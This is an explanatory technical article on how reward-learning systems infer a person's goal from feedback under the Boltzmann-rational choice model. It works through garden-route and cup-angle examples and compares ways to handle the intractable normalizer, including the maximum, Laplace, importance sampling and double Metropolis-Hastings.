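# Inferring goals by comparing human feedback with the best feedback possible

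## How does a system infer a goal from feedback, and why must it consider the alternatives?

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers a person's goal from what they do, say or choose. The field exists because goals are hard to write down. An engineer who tries to put into numbers how a household robot should weigh speed against breakages will usually forget something, and the robot will then pursue an incomplete goal. The evidence about a goal can be a demonstration of the task, a choice between two attempts at it, a push against the robot's arm, or an attempt to switch the robot off. Companies that build chatbots use the same idea in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

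A system can learn from a person's feedback only by considering what else the person could have done. If someone orders soup from a menu of twenty dishes, we learn that they like soup, but if soup is the only dish, we learn at most that they are hungry. The system therefore needs a model of the choice the person faced, and most of the field uses the same model.

### The parts of the model

A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the robot passes through and actions it takes from the start of a task to the end. A *reward function* is a rule that scores every trajectory. The person behaves roughly as if they had some reward function in mind, but the system does not know which one. Each candidate reward function, written θ, is a hypothesis about what the person wants.

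The *choice set*, C, contains all the feedback the person could have given, whether or not anyone lists it. Reward functions score trajectories, but much feedback is not a trajectory. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give the example of the sentence "Do not go over the water", which has no reward by itself. A *grounding function* maps each piece of feedback to the behaviour it stands for. If the feedback fits many trajectories, the function returns a probability distribution over them, and the feedback's score is the average reward under that distribution. R(c, θ) is the score of feedback c under hypothesis θ, after grounding.

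The model then needs a rule for how people choose. A perfect chooser would always pick the option with the highest score, but people slip, get tired and misjudge. The usual rule makes better options more likely without making them certain:

P(c | θ) = exp(β · R(c, θ)) / Z(θ)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A person who follows this rule is called *Boltzmann-rational*, after the physicist whose formula for the energies of gas molecules has the same form. The *rationality coefficient* β sets how reliably the person picks better options. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows toward infinity, the person's choices approach perfection. The *normalizer* Z(θ) is the sum of exp(β · R(c′, θ)) over every option c′ in the choice set, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

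The system learns by applying Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior probability P(θ) for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the likelihood P(c | θ) of the feedback it received, and rescales the results to sum to one. The alternatives affect this calculation only through Z(θ), which differs between hypotheses and so does not cancel when the system compares them.

### Three routes through a garden

Suppose a person shows a delivery robot how to cross a garden that has only three routes. The robot considers whether the person wants it to cross quickly (goal 1) or to spare the flower beds (goal 2).

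| Route | Score under goal 1 | Score under goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a: gravel path | 3 | 2 |
| b: straight across the beds | 10 | 0 |
| c: long detour that clips one bed | 0 | 1 |

The person demonstrates route a. A robot that considered only that route's score would favor goal 1, since the route scores 3 under that goal and 2 under the other. If the robot used exp(3) and exp(2) as likelihoods without normalizing them, and gave both goals equal priors, it would assign goal 1 a probability of about 73 percent.

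With β = 1, the normalizer under goal 1 is exp(3) + exp(10) + exp(0), or about 20.1 + 22,026.5 + 1 = 22,047.6, so the likelihood of route a is 20.1 / 22,047.6, or about 0.0009. Under goal 2, the normalizer is exp(2) + exp(0) + exp(1), or about 7.39 + 1 + 2.72 = 11.11, so the likelihood of route a is 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.665. With equal priors, the posterior probability of goal 2 is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.0009), or about 99.9 percent.

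The conclusion changed because the person did not take route b, which cuts across the beds and which someone in a hurry would almost certainly have taken. Without route b in the choice set, the likelihoods become 0.95 for goal 1 and 0.73 for goal 2, which puts goal 1 slightly ahead again at 57 percent. Nearly all the evidence in the demonstration comes from an option the robot did not see the person take, so a mistake about which options the person had can badly distort the inference.

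The *shortfall* of a piece of feedback under θ is the reward of the best feedback under θ minus the reward of the feedback actually given. Under goal 1 the best route scores 10 and the person's scores 3, a shortfall of 7. Under goal 2 the person took the best route, so the shortfall is 0. Dividing the top and bottom of the choice rule by the exponentiated score of the best option gives an equivalent form:

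P(c | θ) = exp(−β · shortfall of c) / (sum of exp(−β · shortfall of c′) over all c′ in C)

The best option contributes 1 to the new denominator and the others contribute less, so the denominator lies between 1 and the number of options. It roughly counts the options that are about as good as the best. In the garden example, it is 1.001 under goal 1 and 1.50 under goal 2. The feedback favors goal 2 over goal 1 by a factor of about 730, whose natural logarithm is 6.6. The difference in shortfalls adds 7 to that logarithm, and the difference in denominators subtracts 0.4.

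In this case the shortfall accounts for almost all of the difference in likelihood between the goals, but sometimes the denominator matters too. Suppose a third hypothesis is that the person cares about nothing, so every route scores 0. Route a is then tied for best, and its shortfall is 0, the same as under goal 2. But because all three options tie, the denominator is 3 and the likelihood is only a third, half of what goal 2 gets. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal. A test that only checked whether the person did as well as possible could therefore never reject this hypothesis, whereas the full denominator at least lowers its likelihood.

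### Shifts and scale

Adding 100 to the score of every route under goal 1 changes the scores to 103, 110 and 100. This multiplies the numerator and every term of the normalizer by exp(100), which cancels, so the likelihood of route a is still 0.0009. Without the normalizer, the same change would have made goal 1 exp(101) times as likely as goal 2, even though it gives nobody a reason to prefer one route to another. The constant can also be different for each hypothesis, so candidate reward functions don't need to have the same zero point.

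In tasks with many steps, more kinds of changes to the reward leave behaviour the same. The resulting ambiguity is called *partial identifiability*, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) characterizes it exactly for a Boltzmann-rational person with known β. Two reward functions lead to the same behaviour if and only if they differ by two operations. The first, potential shaping, assigns a number to each state, then adds the (discounted) number of the state entered to each step's reward and subtracts the number of the state left. Along a trajectory these terms cancel until only a constant set by the starting state remains, so potential shaping amounts to the garden's +100 spread over time. The second moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. No number of demonstrations in that one environment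 can distinguish reward functions related in these ways.

Multiplying every reward by 2, by contrast, has the same effect as doubling β, because the two enter the rule only as a product. We therefore can't tell from choices alone whether a person cares a little and chooses carefully or cares a lot and chooses carelessly. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) conclude in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, meaning a task where the experimenter already knows what the person wants.

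Most systems avoid the problem by fixing β in advance, but the result then depends on the value chosen. In the garden, β = 0 leaves the two goals equally likely whatever the person does. Goal 2 gets 58 percent with β = 0.1 and 99.9 percent with β = 1. The result also depends on the relative scale of the two goals' scores, which run from 0 to 10 for goal 1 and from 0 to 2 for goal 2. Shrinking goal 1's scores to 0.6, 2 and 0, so that both goals span the same range, lowers goal 2 to 79 percent at β = 1. Goal 2 is still more likely, but a good part of the earlier confidence came from the choice of units.

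### One rule for many kinds of feedback

The garden example used a demonstration, but the same arithmetic works for other kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues generalized it as *reward-rational implicit choice*. Interpreting any human behaviour this way requires specifying the options the person was choosing among and how each option maps to robot behaviour. The Boltzmann rule then gives the probability of the person's choice under each candidate goal. The choice is called "implicit" because the person often isn't given an explicit list of options.

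| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | every possible trajectory | each trajectory stands for itself |
| Comparison | the two trajectories on show | each trajectory stands for itself |
| Switching off | press the button, or do nothing | pressing: the trajectory so far, then standing still; doing nothing: the trajectory the robot was going to complete |

Comparisons are the easy case because the choice set is known and has only two options. The probability of choosing one over the other then depends only on the difference between their scores, a formula statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model.

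A person giving a demonstration chooses from a set of options that nobody has listed. According to Jeon and colleagues, the designer benefits from the person's search through far more options than any screen could display, but risks guessing wrongly what those options were. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that demonstrations also call for a large and possibly infinite choice set, so the normalizer is a sum that nobody can compute term by term, and practical methods approximate it.

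The off switch shows why a system must consider the alternatives. A person who presses it could have left the robot alone. Once the robot matches each option to a trajectory, it can infer from the press that standing still from here on is probably better than what it was about to do. It can then apply that lesson in other situations. Without the comparison, the press would seem to be only an instruction to stop now, with no bearing on rewards. By the same logic, a person who watches and doesn't press the switch gives weak evidence that the plan is acceptable. However, a press doesn't show which part of the remaining plan was bad.

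Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences on a small grid with a rug, using reward functions that weigh being on the rug, getting it dirty, and reaching a goal square. If a person prefers a path around the rug to one over it, the system can eliminate the hypotheses that favour walking on the rug. The comparison does not show how much the person values the goal, because both paths end there. If the person instead demonstrates the path around the rug, the system can eliminate more hypotheses, because the person also passed up trajectories that never reach the goal and ones that graze the rug and dirty it.

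The system can then combine different kinds of feedback in one inference. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function, the system multiplies their likelihoods, each computed with its own choice set, grounding function and β. Kaufmann and colleagues find that almost all the feedback types in their survey reduce to a choice from a set of options, so the scheme applies widely.

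### Why an exponential?

Many formulas would make better options more probable. Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential one by assuming that the person accepts an average loss of ε, meaning that over many choices their expected reward is the best available reward minus ε. Infinitely many probability distributions satisfy that assumption. They then use the principle of maximum entropy to choose the most spread-out one, on the grounds that any other would build in some further claim about the person.

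The calculation is short. Entropy is the sum of −P(c) · log P(c) over the options. Maximize it subject to two constraints, that the probabilities sum to one and that the expected reward equals the best reward minus ε. The standard method of Lagrange multipliers attaches one unknown number to each constraint. Call the number attached to the reward constraint β and the other one λ. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(c) to zero gives

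−log P(c) − 1 + λ + β · R(c) = 0

and therefore P(c) is proportional to exp(β · R(c)). So β starts out as a by-product of the constraint on average loss. Expected reward rises steadily with β unless all options tie, so each ε corresponds to exactly one β. A loss near zero means a very large β. A loss equal to that of picking at random means β = 0, and a person who does worse than random has a negative β.

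Jeon and colleagues present this as a model of *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough, but it matches his idea only loosely. Simon's satisficer rejects any option below a threshold. The constraint here applies only to the average, and the resulting rule gives even terrible options some probability.

The derivation also fixes ε for one reward function, while in practice systems hold β constant across all of them, which is a different assumption. In the garden, β = 1 implies an average loss of 0.42 under goal 2 and 0.007 under goal 1, so using it for both goals amounts to assuming that the person is far more careful if the goal is speed. If the average loss is held at 0.42 under both goals, β for goal 1 falls to about 0.44 and the probability of goal 2 becomes 94 percent. Maximum entropy gives no reason to prefer either assumption.

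### When the person never errs

As β grows without limit, the probability of any option that is not the best approaches zero. Feedback then becomes a set of inequalities, and the system keeps only the reward functions under which the given feedback scores at least as high as every alternative. In the garden, goal 1 is discarded because the given feedback scores 3 under it and an alternative scores 10. Goal 2 passes. The reward function that is zero everywhere also passes, because all options tie under it and the inequalities don't take the number of ties into account. The method is also brittle, because a single mistake by the person can permanently eliminate the true goal.

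When a reward function is a weighted sum of features, each inequality from the feedback cuts the space of possible weights along a flat boundary and rules out one side. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of feedback by the volume of weights that remain. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest region, since one demonstration makes many cuts, and emergency stops left the largest. With unlimited feedback of a single kind, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections and then demonstrations. Comparisons can involve any two trajectories, while a demonstration only compares the best behaviour with the rest.

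An earlier simulation by Jeon and colleagues supports this. On grids of 25 by 25 squares, with 50 different true reward functions and error-free simulated people, asking for demonstrations worked better at first, and asking for comparisons worked better for fine-tuning. Larian and colleagues add that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some ambiguity, which new environments can remove.

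### Where the rule came from

The choice rule is older than reward learning. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce published *Individual Choice Behavior*, which proposed what became known as Luce's choice axiom. The axiom implies, as Decision Science News recounts, that if every option has a positive strength, the chance of picking one is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. The Boltzmann rule is the special case in which strength is exp(β · reward).

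*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) sets out Luce's argument for that special case. The argument assumes that the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the difference between their rewards, and not on what else is available. With three options, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c. The function that turns reward differences into ratios must therefore turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do so are exponentials. So the rule's shape follows partly from the premise that adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. With just two options, there is no chain of ratios to multiply and other curves would also satisfy the premise, so the argument doesn't favor this formula over others for pairwise comparisons.

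The premise fails when options resemble one another. Pitis describes a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The rule gives the paraphrases about 91 percent of the probability and the one distinct answer about 9 percent. The normalizer causes the same problem in goal inference. Listing ten barely different versions of the detour in the garden lowers the likelihood of route a under goal 2 from 0.67 to 0.21, though nothing about the person has changed.

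The rule entered goal inference through *inverse reinforcement learning*, the study of recovering a reward function from demonstrations. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir applied it to single actions in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the probability of an expert taking an action grows exponentially with the action's long-run value, given optimal behaviour afterwards, and use Bayes' rule to get a distribution over reward functions. Their formula for that distribution wrongly treats the normalizer as a constant, which they ignore because their sampling method needs only ratios. The normalizer depends on the reward function, so it does not cancel from those ratios. Taken literally, the formula is the same raw comparison that favoured goal 1 in the garden example. Correcting this takes little computation when there are few actions, since it requires only a sum over the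 actions available in each state visited.

A year later Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential rule to whole trajectories. This changes the predictions even when all options are equally good. If three equally rewarding roads lead from A to B and two of them share their first stretch, a model that chooses action by action splits the probability at the first junction, so the separate road gets 50 percent and the other two get 25 each. A model over whole trajectories gives each road a third. On GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the trajectory model's predicted routes overlapped with the real ones for slightly more of the distance, 78.8 percent on average against 77.3 percent for the action model. Even in this test, Ziebart and colleagues normalized over only a limited class of reasonably good routes to save time.

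RLHF uses the same rule with a choice set of two answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes Boltzmann rationality as the standard model of the people who compare the answers. Practitioners usually treat β as one fixed number for the overall noise in these people's judgements, so a careful judgement and a hurried one get the same weight.

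## When can the single best feedback stand in for all the alternatives?

The garden had three routes, so its normalizer was a sum of three terms. A trajectory for a robot arm with seven joints and twenty waypoints consists of 140 numbers, each of which can take any value in a range. The normalizer is therefore an integral over a 140-dimensional space. For most reward functions this integral has no known formula, and even a grid with ten values per dimension would have 10^140 points.

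The robot needs a separate integral for every hypothesis, because Z(θ) depends on θ. If the hypotheses form a continuum too, such as every possible weighting of speed against spilled coffee, Bayes' rule requires another integral, over θ, to make the posterior add up to one. Statisticians call such problems *doubly intractable*. In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) compare three existing ways to handle the normalizer: ignoring it, estimating it from samples, or replacing it with its largest term. They then adopt another method from statistics that cancels it.

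The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm is a standard way to avoid computing the integral over θ. At each step, it proposes a hypothesis θ′ near the current θ and computes the ratio of the posterior probability of θ′ to that of θ. If the ratio is above one, it moves to θ′. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio. In the long run, it spends time at each hypothesis in proportion to the posterior. The integral over θ cancels from the ratio because it is the same for both hypotheses, but Z(θ) and Z(θ′) differ, so they don't cancel. A run of 10,000 steps would therefore still need about 10,000 integrals over trajectories.

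Simulating feedback is much easier than inferring a goal from it. For a fixed θ, every piece of feedback has the same normalizer, Z, so the Metropolis algorithm can sample trajectories without computing it. *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Haran, Kang and Park, 2026) traces this observation to the 1953 paper that introduced the algorithm. In the Ising model of magnetism, for example, each particle points up or down. With 300 particles, the model has more than 2 × 10^90 configurations, and people could simulate it decades before they had good ways to infer its parameters. Several of the methods below depend on simulation being easier than inference.

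### Keeping only the largest term

Write R*(θ) for the reward of the best feedback under θ. The simplest replacement for Z(θ) is exp(β · R*(θ)), the largest of the terms it adds up. The likelihood becomes

P(c | θ) ≈ exp(β · R(c, θ)) / exp(β · R*(θ)) = exp(−β · shortfall)

The robot now has to find one trajectory for each hypothesis instead of integrating over all trajectories. Planners already find good trajectories, so a robot usually has the necessary software. In the garden example, this replacement changes the denominators from 1.001 and 1.50 to exactly 1. The shortfalls of 7 and 0 then give goal 2 a probability of 99.9 percent, as before.

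With a finite choice set we can bound the error. If there are N options, each term of Z(θ) is at most exp(β · R*(θ)), and one of them equals it. Therefore

exp(β · R*(θ)) ≤ Z(θ) ≤ N · exp(β · R*(θ))

and, taking logarithms, 0 ≤ log Z(θ) − β · R*(θ) ≤ log N. The errors for two hypotheses partly offset each other, so one piece of feedback can shift the log odds between them by at most log N. For the garden that is 1.1. For a robot that makes twenty moves with four choices each, N is about 10^12 and log N is 27.7, enough to swamp most evidence. The bound is a worst case, though. If a single option is best and the next one is worse by Δ, the error is at most log(1 + (N − 1) · exp(−βΔ)), which vanishes as β grows.

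The error reaches log N when all the options tie, as they do under the hypothesis that the person cares about nothing. With the maximum, that hypothesis gets a perfect score whatever the person does. The same defect biases the score toward weak preferences over strong ones, because halving every reward halves every shortfall and so makes the feedback seem to fit better. Designers who use the maximum therefore have to fix the overall size of the reward weights or penalize small weights.

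The maximum handles near-copies of an option better than the formula it approximates does. Near-copies, like the ten detours in the garden, add terms to the sum but do not change its largest term.

The best feedback is the right benchmark only for people whose feedback comes close to it, so whether to use it depends on β. Dividing Z(θ) by the size of the choice set, taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives a benchmark on the same scale as the rewards. This benchmark is close to the average reward over all options when β is near zero, and it rises toward the best reward as β grows. A system that models people as nearly random should therefore measure how much better than average their feedback was.

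### The cup

Hoegerman and Losey illustrate the choice with a robot learning to hold a cup. The cup's angle s ranges from 0 (horizontal) to π/2 (vertical), and the person demonstrates one angle. The robot initially assigns equal probability to two goals. Under the horizontal goal, the reward is −5(s + 1), so the best angle is 0, with a reward of −5. Under the vertical goal, the reward is −(π/2 − s), so the best angle is π/2, with a reward of 0.

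Suppose β = 1 and the person holds the cup at s = 0, exactly as the horizontal goal requires. The demonstration scores −5 under the horizontal goal and −1.57 under the vertical one. A robot that ignores the normalizer compares exp(−5) with exp(−1.57) and gives the horizontal goal a probability of 3 percent. It would favour the vertical goal at every angle, since the horizontal goal never scores above −5 and the vertical goal never scores below −1.57. This error comes mostly from the "+ 1" in the first formula, which subtracts 5 from every option's score. The normalizer would have cancelled that subtraction.

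Subtracting the maximum removes that constant. The shortfalls are 0 and 1.57, so the probability of the horizontal goal is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.57)), or 83 percent.

The exact normalizers can also be computed here because the integrals have only one dimension. Z is exp(−5) · (1 − exp(−7.85)) / 5, or about 0.00135, under the horizontal goal and 1 − exp(−1.57), or about 0.792, under the vertical goal. Dividing by these normalizers gives likelihoods of 5.00 and 0.262 (these are densities, so they can exceed one), and a probability of 95 percent for the horizontal goal. The correct odds are therefore 19 to 1, while using the maximum gives 4.8 to 1.

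The missing factor of four comes from the width of the peaks. Someone who wants the cup horizontal loses 5 units of reward per radian, so their demonstrations will stay close to 0. Someone who wants it vertical loses only 1 unit per radian, so their demonstrations will spread more widely. A demonstration at a narrow peak is therefore stronger evidence than one at a broad peak, but using the maximum gives both the same score.

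### Does the error disappear when people are nearly perfect?

Hoegerman and Losey argue that inference with the maximum converges to exact inference as β goes to infinity. Their plot of the cup example supports this, since the gap between the two beliefs shrinks to nothing. In the odds, however, the error grows. The exact odds for the horizontal goal are the odds from the maximum multiplied by

5 · (1 − exp(−βπ/2)) / (1 − exp(−5βπ/2))

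which rises from 1 at β = 0 toward 5. The beliefs converge only because the evidence becomes overwhelming. At β = 5, odds of 2,600 to 1 and odds of 13,000 to 1 both round to certainty.

The error is no longer hidden at an angle of π/12, or 15 degrees. The shortfall there is 1.31 under both goals, so using the maximum leaves the robot undecided between them at every β.

| β | s = 0, maximum | s = 0, exact | s = π/12, maximum | s = π/12, exact |
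|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 61% | 50% | 57% |
| 1 | 83% | 95% | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.96% | 99.99% | 50% | 83% |

The paper's proof replaces the integral over trajectories with a finite sample, and the claim is true for a finite set. If the cup could take only whole-degree angles, the factor between exact and approximate odds would be 3.6 at β = 10 and 1.2 at β = 100, because the peaks eventually become narrower than the gaps between angles. On a continuum, some angles are always close enough to the best one to contribute to the integral, so the ratio of the peaks' widths affects the odds however large β becomes.

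A nearly perfect person would almost never hold the cup at 15 degrees under either goal, so the robot's beliefs will usually be right for the demonstrations such people actually give. The approximation is more dangerous with careless people, with whom more data can make it worse. With β = 0.5, a person who wants the cup horizontal holds it on average at 0.37 radians. After ten demonstrations at that angle, the robot should assign the horizontal goal a probability of 99.9 percent. A robot that uses the maximum assigns it 4 percent, and becomes more confident in the wrong goal with each further demonstration because the width error recurs every time. Above a β of about 0.75, the evidence in the shortfalls is strong enough that the robot still reaches the right answer.

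### Correcting for width

The Laplace approximation puts the width back. Near a smooth peak, the reward falls away from R*(θ) like an upside-down bowl. Let A be the matrix of its curvatures there (the second derivatives with their signs reversed), and let d be the number of dimensions. Replacing the reward with that bowl turns the integrand into a Gaussian, whose integral is known:

Z(θ) ≈ exp(β · R*(θ)) · (2π/β)^(d/2) / √det(A)

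The determinant det(A) measures how sharply the peak falls off in all directions together. The middle factor is the same for all hypotheses and cancels, so the only correction to the likelihood is to multiply exp(−β · shortfall) by √det(A). This correction does not depend on β, so increasing β cannot remove it.

The cup's peaks lie at the ends of the range, where the reward is still sloping rather than leveling off, so each peak's width is 1/(β × slope). At β = 1, the widths are 0.2 and 1, and correcting for them gives a belief of 96 percent, close to the exact 95 percent.

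The maximum can stand in for all the alternatives when the hypotheses have peaks of about the same shape. Suppose a person is reaching for one of several spots on a table and loses reward in proportion to the square of the distance from it. Moving the target moves the peak without changing its height or width, so the maximum gives the right odds as long as the targets are well away from the table's edge. But if the hypotheses differ in how much the person cares about precision, the peaks differ in width, and small differences multiply across dimensions. A 10 percent difference in curvature along each of the arm's 140 dimensions changes the odds by a factor of about 790.

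Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, use the Laplace approximation without a planner. They expand the reward around the demonstration itself instead of around the best trajectory. Let g be the gradient of the reward at the demonstration and A the curvature there. With β = 1, the approximate log-likelihood is

−½ gᵀA⁻¹g + ½ log det(A) − (d/2) log 2π

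If the reward were exactly quadratic, the first term, ½ gᵀA⁻¹g, would be the difference between the highest possible reward and the demonstration's reward. The second term corrects for the width of the peak. To compute both terms, the robot needs only the reward's derivatives at the one trajectory it has seen.

The drawback is that the robot compares the demonstration only with small variations of it. Levine and Koltun see this as an advantage because they no longer have to assume that people find the best solution overall. A driver might, for example, take every turn perfectly on a route that is not the best one. But in the garden, nearly all the evidence came from the shortcut across the beds, which is not a small variation of the gravel path, so a robot that looked only near the demonstrated route would have missed it. The formula also breaks down when the demonstration lies in a valley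 or on a straight slope, as it does with the cup's reward, because the determinant is then not guaranteed to be positive. Levine and Koltun handle such cases by adding artificial curvature at the start and gradually removing it as the algorithm improves the reward function.

### When ignoring the normalizer is harmless

A robot can leave out Z(θ) if Z(θ) has the same value for every hypothesis, as in the table example. Hoegerman and Losey conclude that when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the weight vector has length one, Z(θ) is constant if and only if the possible feature values form a sphere centred at zero.

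The condition is neither necessary nor sufficient. A solid ball of evenly spread feature values works as well as a hollow sphere, since it also looks the same from every direction. A sphere fails if most trajectories cluster near one of its poles, because Z is then larger for weights that point toward that pole. The relevant property is how densely the trajectories fill each direction. Real tasks rarely have such symmetry. For example, distance travelled and height above the table cannot be negative, so those features can't be centred on zero unless the designer shifts them.

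### Sums that a computer can finish

In a small discrete world, the robot can compute Z(θ) exactly. The reward of a trajectory is a sum over its steps, so trajectories that pass through the same state at the same time share the rest of the calculation. Dynamic programming exploits this by working backwards from the last step. In a world without chance, it assigns each state the value

V(state) = log of the sum, over actions, of exp(β · reward + V(next state))

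and the value of the starting state is log Z(θ). On a grid of 100 squares with four moves and twenty steps, this takes 8,000 terms instead of 10^12. If one replaces the log of the sum with a maximum, the same procedure becomes an ordinary planner that finds the best trajectory. The two cost about the same, so on a small grid the approximation saves nothing.

Ziebart and colleagues used dynamic programming of this kind. Levine and Koltun point out that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe them. For example, if ten joint angles and speeds can each take ten values, there are 10^10 states.

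### Estimating the normalizer from samples

For larger problems, the robot can draw trajectories at random and average exp(β · reward) over them. This average differs from Z(θ) only by a factor, the volume of the choice set, which is the same for all hypotheses and cancels. But the trajectories that contribute most to the average may be rare. At β = 25, the horizontal peak in the cup example has a width of 0.008 radians, about half a percent of the range, and ten random angles have a 5 percent chance of including one that close to the best. With ten samples on the cup example, Hoegerman and Losey found that sampling was more accurate than the maximum at low β and less accurate at high β.

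Importance sampling draws more often from the regions that matter and corrects for having done so. If the robot draws trajectories from a distribution q, it divides each term by the probability of drawing it:

Z(θ) ≈ average of exp(β · R(τ, θ)) / q(τ) over the sampled trajectories τ

The ideal q is proportional to exp(β · R), which is the distribution of the person's own behaviour under θ. This distribution changes with each hypothesis, so nobody can write it down in advance. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) therefore improves q and the reward function together. The robot draws trajectories from its current behaviour, uses them to estimate Z and update the reward, and then improves its behaviour under the new reward. With this method, a real robot learned to place a dish gently in a rack without a model of the physics.

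Finn and colleagues also show that without the division by q, which some earlier methods left out, the estimate does not converge to the right likelihood and the robot fails to recover good reward functions. They also had to add the demonstrations to the samples used to estimate Z. Otherwise, with small batches, the algorithm could raise the likelihood without limit by giving the demonstrations ever higher rewards, because those rewards would not enter the estimate of Z.

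The same gap can make estimates erratic. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) warns of very high variance if q misses some high-reward trajectories, and gives half the weight in the sampling distribution to the demonstrations. But q need not be perfect. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), improving q for a few steps after each reward update can be enough, since the division corrects for the remaining error.

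Guided cost learning searches for one good reward function rather than a posterior over all of them. It follows the gradient of the log-likelihood. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this gradient is the features of the demonstrations minus the features the model expects under the current weights, a result restated in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026). Taking the maximum replaces the expected features with those of the single best trajectory, so each update moves the weights toward what the person did and away from what the planner would have done.

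*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) comes close to that extreme. Its normalizer contains the demonstration and a few trajectories that a solver finds optimal under recent guesses at the weights. In a test with a point moving around obstacles, only the latest of the solver's trajectories was kept, so the likelihood compared just two trajectories. The method converged after six, two and two rounds in worlds with one, four and five obstacles. One of the two rival methods, which started from twenty noisy variations of the demonstration, did not learn to avoid the obstacles. The conditions suited a maximum because the solver had produced the demonstrations from known weights, so they contained no human error. Without safeguards, such as a test that each new set of weights brings the solver's trajectory closer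 to the demonstration, the method failed to recover a good reward function.

### Making the normalizer cancel

A robot that wants a posterior over hypotheses can avoid estimating Z at all. The exchange algorithm, as *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (2012) sets it out, adds one step to Metropolis–Hastings. After proposing θ′, it simulates a piece of feedback w from a person whose goal is θ′. It then computes the ratio

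[P(θ′) / P(θ)] · exp(β · [R(c, θ′) − R(c, θ)]) · exp(β · [R(w, θ) − R(w, θ′)])

and uses it to decide whether to move, as before. The last factor stands in for Z(θ)/Z(θ′). *Noisy Monte Carlo* (2014) describes it as a replacement for that ratio, and a line of algebra shows why it works: averaged over all the w that a person with goal θ′ might give, it equals Z(θ)/Z(θ′) exactly. A hypothesis that gives high scores to everything gains nothing, because it also gives a high score to the simulated feedback.

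We can check the algorithm on the cup example, with the person holding the cup at 0 and β set to 1. The algorithm alternates between proposing one goal and the other. For a move from horizontal to vertical, all the constants cancel and the acceptance ratio is exp(−6w), where w is the angle chosen by a simulated person with the vertical goal. That person usually holds the cup fairly upright, so the algorithm accepts only 5.2 percent of these proposals, averaged over w. For a move in the other direction, the ratio is at least 1, so it always accepts. It therefore spends 19 times as long on the horizontal goal as on the vertical one, which matches the exact answer of 95 percent without computing an integral.

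The algorithm requires w to come from exactly the right distribution, which is rarely possible for complicated models. Double Metropolis–Hastings, the method that Hoegerman and Losey bring to robotics, takes w from a second, inner Metropolis–Hastings run that samples trajectories under θ′. It is hard to choose how long this inner run should be. Hoegerman and Losey start it at one of the person's demonstrations. If it stops too soon, w is still close to that demonstration, the last two factors of the ratio nearly cancel, and the robot's belief stays near the prior. In the cup example, an inner run of zero steps would leave the belief at 50 percent.

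Hoegerman and Losey say their method learns the person's reward in the limit of long runs. Haran and colleagues, however, classify Double Metropolis–Hastings as inexact even in that limit, because the theory needs the inner and outer runs to grow together. They note that the usual convergence checks do not apply, and recommend a diagnostic that tests whether the samples satisfy an identity that holds for the true posterior. On a simulated 30-by-30 image with four colours, the diagnostic indicated that each step needed at least 100 inner updates. *Bayesian Inference in the Presence of Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2017) finds that the inner run usually has to lengthen in proportion to the dimension of the data, so long trajectories will be harder still.

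Hoegerman and Losey's algorithm also mishandles multiple independent demonstrations. Three demonstrations introduce three copies of Z(θ), and cancelling them takes three simulated trajectories, but the algorithm simulates one and uses it three times. For three demonstrations of the cup at 0, the correct odds are about 6,900 to 1, while the published rule gives 65 to 1 even with perfect simulations. The robot still favours the right goal here, but with much less confidence than the evidence warrants.

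### Tests with simulated and real people

Hoegerman and Losey compared the four methods on three simulated tasks: pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee. Each task had two features to trade off, such as how far the box moved against how far the arm travelled. For each task, they simulated 100 people with random goals, who each gave three demonstrations. They tested β = 5, just above the level at which the simulated people acted almost at random, and β = 25, where those people almost always chose the best trajectory. They measured error as the distance between the true weights and the robot's average estimate.

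Double Metropolis–Hastings had the lowest error in every task at both levels of β, and ignoring the normalizer had the highest. Its advantage over both sampling and the maximum was statistically significant for box-pushing at β = 5. The maximum still had a higher error at β = 25, which is consistent with a width error that does not shrink as β grows, though an imperfect search for the best trajectory could also explain it. On the cup task, double Metropolis–Hastings took only 20 percent longer than the other methods for the same number of steps.

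The simulated people followed the Boltzmann rule exactly, and the robot had an accurate model of the world. These conditions favour whichever method computes the rule most accurately, so we can't tell from the simulations whether a better normalizer helps with people who don't follow the rule.

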